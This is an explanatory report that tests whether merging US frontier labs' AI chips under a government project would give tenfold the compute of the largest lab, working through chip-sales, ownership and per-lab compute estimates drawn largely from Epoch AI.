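# US frontier labs' combined AI compute compared with the largest single lab's

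## The claim about pooled compute and how to test it

AI developers train and run their models on AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. "Compute" is the computing power these chips provide. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research organization Epoch AI, lists the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five are American, and they are the frontier labs discussed below. Since 2024, several researchers and one commission that reports to Congress have considered a project in which the US government would take charge of advanced AI development. In some versions, the government would also pool the labs' chips.

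The claim to test is that such a merger would let one project train a model with about ten times as much compute as any lab could use alone. If the claim is true, the government could get this increase by reorganizing existing machines. If pooling provides only three or four times as much, the rest of the tenfold increase has to come from taking chips away from other work or buying more.

### Where the figure of ten comes from

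The idea of a national project is much better documented than the pooled compute figure. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, as Berg and Ho (2025) recount in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for speed because Chinese labs are serious contenders, and for strong oversight of whatever the government builds.

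Earlier in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he forecast that the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He wrote that the West would want to "use every GPU we can find". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the companies would either contract with the government or be "DPA'd so all their compute goes to the government". The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the act might also support a de facto ban on frontier training outside a government project, though lawyers could contest that use.

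*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, comes closer to the claim. It holds that "amalgamating all western compute would speed up AGI development". It gives no multiple for the speedup, and it lists things that could cancel it: bureaucracy, less innovation, and Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan. A separate Forethought proposal, *An international project to develop AGI*, envisages "significantly larger training runs", but the project would pay for them. Most visions of a national project include both new money and pooled chips, which are separate sources of growth.

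None of these works attributes a tenfold gain to pooling alone. The closest published estimate is in a footnote by Berg and Ho, who estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. They equate this with moving AI scaling forward by about a year, which is consistent with training compute growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would move scaling forward by about 20 months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines a smaller step, in which the leading company's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%.

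Other factors of ten appear in related work. Berg and Ho find that a data center of roughly 2028 scale could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated, which is a comparison between two forecasts. Forethought suggests a rule that would require the leading lab to sell models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best one. Neither concerns pooling labs' compute, and any link to the pooling claim is a guess. Ten is best treated as a threshold that pooling either reaches or does not.

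A merger is also only one form that a government project could take. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated who would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone builds it in the United States by 2035. They gave a government-led project 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. They gave 14% to a government-led consortium of labs, the form closest to pooling, and 9% to a single private contractor, which need not involve a merger. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 brought the question of state control to public attention.

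### Training runs, FLOP and H100-equivalents

A training run turns an untrained neural network into a working model. The network contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Chips pass data through it, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error, repeating this for weeks or months. The usual measure of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Counting only chips would be misleading because chips differ in speed and labs may run them for different lengths of time.

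*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, an increase of 10,000 times, or four powers of ten. A tenfold gain is one power of ten, so it makes up a quarter of that increase on this scale.

Four quantities determine the size of a run:

run size in FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time in seconds

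Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 3.7 million or so Nvidia GPUs with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second. At 30% utilization over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time of the estimate.

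Fleets contain many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI measures their combined compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. It converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate.

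The H100e unit makes fleets easy to add, but it measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, the network between chips and the software that each type of chip needs. A pool of Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs has a definite total in H100e, but that total does not guarantee that the chips could work on one training run. Patel doubted that merging complicated research operations from different companies would speed anything up. Aschenbrenner replied that a project could run the main stage of training on GPUs with one lab's code and a secondary stage on TPUs with another's. That may well work, but it divides the chips between stages, while the tenfold claim is about all of them working on the same job.

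Labs also have other uses for their chips. Inference means running a trained model, either for paying customers or for the lab's own staff and experiments. R&D compute is all the compute used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, and the final training run that produces the released model. A merged project could cut back on serving customers more easily than on experiments. Berg and Ho point out that a large increase in scale tends to require preliminary runs, which take additional time, and suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

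### Owners and users

The company that trains models on a chip often doesn't own it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Pairings like Microsoft/OpenAI and Amazon/Anthropic are therefore a simplification, because they leave out at least three of the two labs' suppliers, including Google, which has its own frontier lab.

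Of the other labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with very large fleets, and xAI built its own Colossus cluster in a little over four months. But a parent company's fleet can be a poor guide to how much compute its lab can use. Google rents out much of its compute or allocates it to other internal purposes, so DeepMind can't use that portion.

An owner count assigns each chip to the company that owns it, and a user count assigns it to the lab that uses it. Either method works by itself, but mixing them can count the same chip twice. For example, if Anthropic rents a chip from Google, adding Google's whole fleet to Anthropic's rented capacity counts that chip once for each company.

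The choice also depends on what the government would merge. If only the labs joined, they would bring their leases and internal allocations, and counting compute by user would measure the pool. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner describes in Situational Awareness also includes the major cloud companies, which could contribute chips that now serve banks, retailers and other customers. That pool would be bigger, but part of the gain would come from taking chips from those customers rather than from merging the labs.

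### The pooling ratio

The pooling ratio is the combined compute of a group divided by the compute of its largest member:

pooling ratio = (C1 + C2 + … + Cn) ÷ (the largest of C1 … Cn)

Here C1 to Cn are the members' fleets in H100e. The ratio also equals 1 divided by the largest member's share of the total, so if the largest member has a quarter of the group's compute, the ratio is 4.

This definition rules out a tenfold ratio for five labs, whatever their chip counts. No lab's fleet can be bigger than the largest, so the ratio for five labs cannot exceed 5, and it reaches 5 only if all five fleets are equal. A ratio of 10 would take at least ten labs, even if they were all the same size. For five labs to reach tenfold, something other than adding their fleets together would have to supply a further factor of at least two.

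### Ten times larger than what?

The claim conflates three comparisons, and a hypothetical example shows how much their results can differ. Suppose five labs have fleets of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2 million H100e. Assume throughout that every run lasts equally long and achieves the same utilization.

Compare the fleets first. The pool has 14 million H100e and the largest lab has 4 million, so the ratio is 3.5.

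If the leading lab, working alone, can spare a quarter of its fleet for its largest training run, it can use 1 million H100e. A project that also spares a quarter of its pool can use 3.5 million, so the gain is again 3.5 times. Berg and Ho make the same assumption in their footnote, holding constant the ratio between a project's total compute and its largest run. But if the project stops serving most customers and puts three-quarters of the pool into one run, it can use 10.5 million H100e, and the claim appears to hold.

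Whether the claim has come true depends on how "could" is interpreted. In an emergency or under government orders, the leading lab might also devote three-quarters of its fleet to a single run. It would then have 3 million H100e for that run, and the project's advantage would fall back to 3.5. The extra factor of three came from reassigning chips to a single run, which a lab can do without merging with anyone. A fair test has to apply the same rule for allocating chips to the project and the lab, or be clearly labeled as a comparison between a national emergency effort and a company's normal operations.

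The remaining comparison is with the largest run so far, and large multiples are easy to reach here because fleets grow quickly. If the record run in the example used 100,000 H100e, the leading lab alone could beat it tenfold with only a quarter of its fleet, and the pool could beat it 35-fold with the same fraction. Berg and Ho's headline projection is a comparison of this kind. It describes a national project with a run about 500 times larger than the mid-2025 record, and it includes years of new chip purchases.

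To test the claim, we first use sales and company disclosures to estimate how many chips each company owns, and then estimate how much compute each lab can use. Dividing the labs' total by the largest lab's fleet gives the pooling ratio. We then subtract the compute that inference and research already take up, since a project can train only on what it can free. Finally, we use the formula for run size to convert the remaining chips into FLOP, and compare the result with the leading lab's best effort and the published projections for a merged project.

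## Counting the chips each company owns

Large technology companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so outsiders start with chip sellers. Nvidia, the largest, reports its revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by chip prices gives an estimate of how many chips it sold, and filings and analysts' estimates help show who bought them. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need separate estimates because each company orders them for itself.

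### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data center division sells both chips and the equipment that connects them, so only part of its revenue counts as chip sales. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the division took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data starts from the compute figure and subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services.

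The next step is to split the revenue among chip models, which differ in price and speed. Nvidia doesn't publish a full breakdown, but its managers give investors hints. They reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the chip generation that followed the H100, for the quarter ending in January 2025. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue.

Prices are harder to pin down. Press and analyst reports put the H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, and some of those figures include part of the server around the chip. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000. The rest is arithmetic:

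number of chips = revenue from a model ÷ its average price

For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* puts sales of the B300, a Blackwell chip, at about $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, with a price of $43,000 per chip. That works out to 541,000 chips. Each is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so that quarter's B300s add 1.37 million H100e.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Converted to H100e, Huang's figures come to about 8% more compute than the model's, so the counts below may be a little low.

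### From chips to buyers

Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so its list of direct customers doesn't reliably show who ends up with them. But Nvidia does tell investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its biggest final customers. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" made up about half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. These four and Meta are the hyperscalers, the largest data center owners, and together they accounted for slightly over half of that revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026.

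These disclosures limit what the companies' shares can add up to, but each company's share has to be estimated by analysts. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or about 21% of its data center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

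Most of those estimates stop in early 2025, just before Nvidia's sales nearly tripled in H100e terms. To extend them, Epoch AI looked at capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its capital budget on Nvidia in 2025. That is hard to believe when AI was driving the budget up, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It kept Microsoft's share at 21% and estimated about 9% each for Amazon and Google and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

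A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because big buyers get discounts. If h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount, they get more chips per dollar than the average price implies, by this factor:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

### Microsoft as a worked example

Microsoft is the easiest hyperscaler to estimate because most of its AI chips come from Nvidia. The Nvidia sales below exclude models designed for China and come from *AI Chip Production*, except for the last quarter. That quarter was incomplete when Epoch AI compiled the table in January 2026, so its figure of 2.96 million H100e shipped comes from *Ranked*, a data graphic by Voronoi. Microsoft's share is lower that quarter because Epoch AI reduced all five hyperscalers' shares until they summed to 53%.

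| Period | Nvidia sales (million H100e) | Microsoft's share | Microsoft's chips (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 1.21 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 2024 | 3.18 | 21% | 0.67 |
| January to September 2025 | 5.89 | 21% | 1.24 |
| October to December 2025 | 2.96 | about 19% | 0.56 |
| Total | 13.24 | | 2.72 |

The total is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025 at over 13 million H100e. Adjusting for the bulk discount raises Microsoft's 2.72 million to between 2.8 and 2.9 million. Microsoft also buys from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 30% of AMD's main AI chips in 2024, and assuming the same share in 2025 adds up to 0.3 million H100e. This brings Microsoft's holding to about 3.1 million.

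The quarterly sales figures have 90% ranges from roughly 15% below the central estimate to 17% above it. If every quarter erred in the same direction, Microsoft would have between 2.4 and 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales is also uncertain. In a 2024 estimate, Epoch AI let the largest customer's share of Nvidia's revenue vary from 12% to 25%.

### Chips that companies order for themselves

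Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which arranges their production and sells them to Google. Neither company publishes the number of chips sold. Epoch AI estimates it by dividing Google's spending on TPUs by the price per chip. It estimates the spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. Google spent roughly $12 to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025.

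*AI Chip Production* puts Google's cost for a TPU v6e at about $4,100. Each chip counts as 0.93 H100e, so Google paid about $4,400 per H100e, compared with about $17,000 per H100e for a B300. Neither figure covers a complete system, but the difference helps explain how Google could own the most compute while Microsoft had the larger capital budget.

The TPU estimate is sensitive to when Google switched from one TPU model to the next. A v6e has almost five times the peak speed of the v5e before it, so assuming the switch came a few months earlier adds a lot of compute but few chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records such a revision in January 2026, when new assumptions about the mix of models raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36% but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only about 5%.

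Amazon's Trainium chips have been even harder to count, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* ranks them as its least certain estimate. Epoch AI first inferred about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from the size of Amazon's data centers, then cut this to 1.4 million in March 2026 after finding a disclosure from Amazon. Each chip has about two-thirds the computing power of an H100, so the cut removed about 0.7 million H100e, around a quarter of what Amazon would otherwise have appeared to own.

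For xAI, Epoch AI adds up the capacity of the company's two big data centers in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, rather than using sales figures.

### Holdings at the end of 2025

Epoch AI gives totals for Google, Meta and xAI. The table's figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are calculated by applying Epoch AI's shares as just described. Amazon's figure also includes 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and a smaller number of older ones.

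| Owner | Central estimate (million H100e) | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.3 to 5.7 |
| Microsoft | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.6 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Amazon | 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| xAI | 0.55 | no range available |

Google's range reflects only its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts these at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other ranges reflect only the uncertainty in Nvidia's total sales. Including uncertainty about each buyer's share would widen all of them, especially Oracle's, because few analysts covered its purchases before 2025.

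Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The five hyperscalers together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table's figures for the five sum to 13.7 million H100e, or 69% of a world total of about 20 million, which is close to Epoch AI's 71%. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Much of the rest belonged to smaller cloud companies. The largest of these is CoreWeave, with about 0.85 million H100e.

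These totals exclude the AI chips that Microsoft and Meta designed themselves. Epoch AI leaves them out because the volumes are far smaller than Google's or Amazon's, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips.

Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely. Its *FAQ* says the count is meant to show which company controls the chips, so all of Colossus 2 is counted as xAI's even though outside investors own part of it. Because the table lists chips by owner, OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in it, and Google's and Meta's totals cover far more than their frontier labs.

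### Chips sold and chips operating

The world total of 20 million H100e counts chips that vendors had sold by the end of 2025, and many of them were not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker that still has to build and ship the servers. The buyer then has to install them in a data center with enough power. The time between the recorded sale and operation is called the deployment lag.

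Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the number of operating chips by counting the chips that vendors had sold some months earlier. With a one-quarter lag, the chips operating at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter lag, the figure is about 12 million. The lag matters this much because sales were growing quickly. Vendors shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of everything they had sold since 2022. A one-quarter lag lowers the estimate for Google from 5 million H100e to around 4 million.

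CoreWeave publishes its power capacity and, in some years, its number of chips, which allows a closer look at how quickly it puts them to use. In May 2025 it reported that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By the end of the year it was installing some chips within weeks. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave then owned about 852,000 H100e and had 781,000 running, or 92%. If other cloud companies are that quick, most of the worldwide gap must arise before the chips reach them. But CoreWeave does little besides run AI chips and had a strong reason to hurry, so it may not be typical.

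The lag matters less for comparing companies than for the world total, since it lowers every company's count. xAI is an exception because its 0.55 million H100e are almost all operating chips, while the hyperscalers' figures are for chips sold. A fair comparison would either cut the hyperscalers' figures by about a fifth or add the chips that xAI had bought but not yet switched on.

### The choice of unit

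Epoch AI now compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed, whereas its 2024 estimate used 16-bit speed. Most chips have the same H100-equivalent (H100e) value either way because, like the H100, they run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Older chips that run no faster at 8 bits count for half as much under the current method. Google's TPU v4, for example, counts as 0.14 H100e instead of 0.28. There are too few of these older chips to affect the 2025 totals, but the choice of measure matters when comparing those totals with older counts.

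Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. The conversion is therefore more useful for estimating how large a training run could be than for estimating how many chips a company needs to serve its customers.

### Errors that move together

The company figures in the table share most of their inputs, so their errors are not independent. If Nvidia's real prices were 10% lower than Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia would have sold about 11% more chips, and the Nvidia holdings of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle would all rise by that much. Google's total would rise by only about 3%, because TPUs make up three-quarters of its compute. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when there is little doubt about which company owns more.

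Errors in each company's estimated share would hardly change the combined total. Nvidia's disclosures show roughly how much the hyperscalers bought together, so if Amazon bought less than Epoch AI thinks, some of the others bought more.

An error in the TPU count changes only Google's total. Because Google is the largest holder, this is the most damaging kind of error when comparing the combined total with the largest single one. The January 2026 revision shows that the error can be large.

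### How earlier estimates held up

In November 2024 CharlesD, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, which included forecasts for the end of 2025. The method was similar to Epoch AI's but used rumored orders in place of future sales. For Microsoft, CharlesD started from 750,000 to 900,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and added 850,000 Blackwell chips, each worth 2.2 H100s, for a total of 2.6 to 2.8 million H100e. The other forecasts below come from the same arithmetic with CharlesD's other inputs.

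| Owner | CharlesD's forecast for end of 2025 (million H100e) | Later estimate (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.2 to 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 to 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Meta | about 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Amazon | 0.9, plus chips it already had | 2.3 |
| xAI | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.55 |

CharlesD's forecasts for Microsoft and Meta, which rely on Nvidia, came close to Epoch AI's estimates, partly because errors canceled out. CharlesD expected Nvidia to sell about 5 million Blackwells in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures imply a little over 3 million. But Epoch AI counts each one as 2.53 H100e instead of CharlesD's 2.2 and gives Microsoft a larger share of them, so both methods put Microsoft's gain in Nvidia chips that year at about 1.9 million H100e. CharlesD noted that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate probably drew on much of the same material, which makes the match weaker evidence than agreement between independent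 estimates would be.

The forecast's large errors were for Google and Amazon, the two companies with big chip programs of their own. CharlesD's starting point for Google, 1 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, agrees with Epoch AI's later data. The forecast then assumed that TPUs would supply two-thirds of the compute Google added in 2025, but they supplied closer to four-fifths of a much larger amount. CharlesD was also doubtful about Trainium, which Amazon had only begun to ship in quantity. For xAI, the actual figure was at the bottom of a wide range based on Elon Musk's stated plans, with some allowance for exaggeration.

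Epoch AI's own figures have changed just as much. Its estimate for mid-2024, which Voronoi reproduced, was 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. The newer quarterly data, added up to the same date, total only about 0.7 million for Google. Some of the difference comes from the change of unit, and some is because the newer data start in late 2022 and leave out TPUs that Google bought before then.

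### Growth during 2026

Fleets have grown a great deal since the end of 2025. In a data insight of October 29, 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip generation, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

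If sales kept to that trend from the 4.5 million H100e of late 2025, vendors would have sold about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, which is more than the total stock at the start of the year. The table of holdings is therefore a much better guide to how compute was divided among the companies than to how much each has now.

Google no longer gets all of the TPUs that Broadcom ships. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, according to a November finding listed on Epoch AI's *Josh You* page. That is about half of the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to receive 10% to 20% of the year's production. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's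 chief executive, Hock Tan, lists the TPUs for Anthropic separately from Google's, along with custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Crediting all of Broadcom's AI chips to Google would therefore overstate Google's lead.

Ownership has also become a less reliable indicator of who uses the chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic since May 2026, according to State of AI Report's *Compute Index*. Counting by owner still assigns Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100e to SpaceX, although Anthropic runs models on them.

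## Estimating how much compute each lab can use

Counting these holdings by user requires estimating how many chips each frontier lab can use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI includes rented chips even when they are idle.

The labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI built a separate model for each lab from the evidence it could find. Each uncertain input has a range of possible values. Epoch AI draws a random value from each range, calculates the lab's total, and repeats this many times. The central estimate is the median of the results, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Multiplying the medians of the inputs doesn't give exactly the median of the result, so the calculations below can be off by a percent or two.

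| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | 90% interval | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 0.28 to 0.49 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 0.21 to 0.78 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 |

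Some of the estimates are much more uncertain than others. For SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, the top of the interval is only 1.3 times the bottom. For Meta Superintelligence Labs, it is 2.7 times the bottom, because Meta has never said how much of its fleet the lab gets.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

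OpenAI didn't say what kind of power it meant. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes that figure and partly because facility power would imply a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e for OpenAI. With small allowances for rounding and reporting errors, the model's estimate is 1,950 megawatts (MW), with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

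The next step is to work out which chips that power feeds. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, reportedly on contracts that run for several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, shifted by a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters. An H100 draws about 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network. A GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt therefore supports:

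H100: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 690 H100e

GB200: (1,000,000 ÷ 2,090) × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e

A longer lag means fewer Blackwells in the fleet and less compute for the same power. The model's central estimate is about 890 H100e per megawatt, or 1.74 million H100e in total, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The power figure is OpenAI's own, but the chip mix is an assumption.

OpenAI's cloud spending gives a second estimate of its compute that doesn't depend on power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending rose smoothly, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Dividing the spending rate by the rental price per chip gives the size of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e this way, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. That is within 6% of the power estimate and implies a price of roughly $1.70 per H100e-hour,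 close to what cloud companies charged for long contracts that year.

The two methods' estimates are further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while a year's spending has to be converted into a rate on a single day. By the power estimates, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while its power roughly tripled. Compute grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

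### Anthropic

The main evidence on Anthropic's compute is a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI used the comparison to argue that its own growth was "materially ahead and widening". OpenAI therefore had a motive to understate Anthropic's compute, and Epoch AI allows for this with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

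Nvidia's sales mix can't convert this power into chips, because Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and, above all, Amazon's Trainium2. A Trainium2 chip draws about 871 watts of IT power and counts as 0.66 H100e, which gives 754 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia chips and TPUs are close enough in efficiency for Epoch AI to treat them as one group at 977. It estimates that Trainium2 made up 52% of Anthropic's power, with a range of 35% to 70%, and raises that chip's efficiency by 1%:

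0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 865 H100e per MW

865 × 1,377 MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. The Trainium2 share is a judgment, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Evidence from data centers makes a total above 1 million H100e plausible for Anthropic. The Indiana campus of Project Rainier, Amazon's data center program for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100e. Anthropic probably also uses another large Amazon site in Mississippi, which has about 200,000 H100e. From the two campuses, Epoch AI infers that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium. The model's central values imply about 540,000. The rest of the total would be the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented.

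Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with that total. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although according to OpenAI's memo, Anthropic had about 74% as much power. If Anthropic had also had 42% as much compute as OpenAI, it would have had only 0.73 million H100e, below the low end of the interval.

Timing may explain the gap. The bill covers the whole year, while the power figure is for its last day, so rapid growth late in the year would add little to the bill. Anthropic may also have paid less for its compute, since Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. For price alone to explain the gap, Anthropic would have had to pay about 39% less per H100e than OpenAI. That is a large discount, though the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar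 speed. The two companies may also have counted costs differently. The spending suggests that 1.4 GW is too high, but OpenAI had a motive to understate it, so the wide interval seems right.

Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic for the end of 2024, so it estimated the lab's compute from spending alone. A spending rate of $3.58 billion a year, at $1.95 per H100e-hour, gives 209,000 H100e. Anthropic's apparent 5.7-fold growth in 2025 is less reliable than OpenAI's 4.5-fold growth because Anthropic's estimates for the start and end of the year used different methods.

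### Google DeepMind

The size of Google's fleet is fairly well known, but DeepMind's share of it is hard to estimate. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were operating.

Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. The other half served everything else at Google. DeepMind's models use part of both halves, because Google Cloud includes most of the Gemini service for businesses as well as the chips that outside customers rent. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half, with a range of 20% to 61%, and 57% of the internal half, with a range of 40% to 81%:

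DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

0.46 × 3.42 million ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The full model gives a median of 1.58 million and an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. Only the split between Google Cloud and the rest comes from Google, which didn't say whether it was dividing power, money or computing speed. DeepMind's shares of the two parts are guesses, although some evidence constrains them.

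The business version of Gemini probably used less than 1 million H100e of Google's cloud compute. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, ranks Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI in sales of AI to businesses, and Epoch AI doubts that Anthropic used as much as 1 million H100e to serve its models. Google's cloud compute totaled about 1.7 million operating H100e, so DeepMind's share of it was probably under half.

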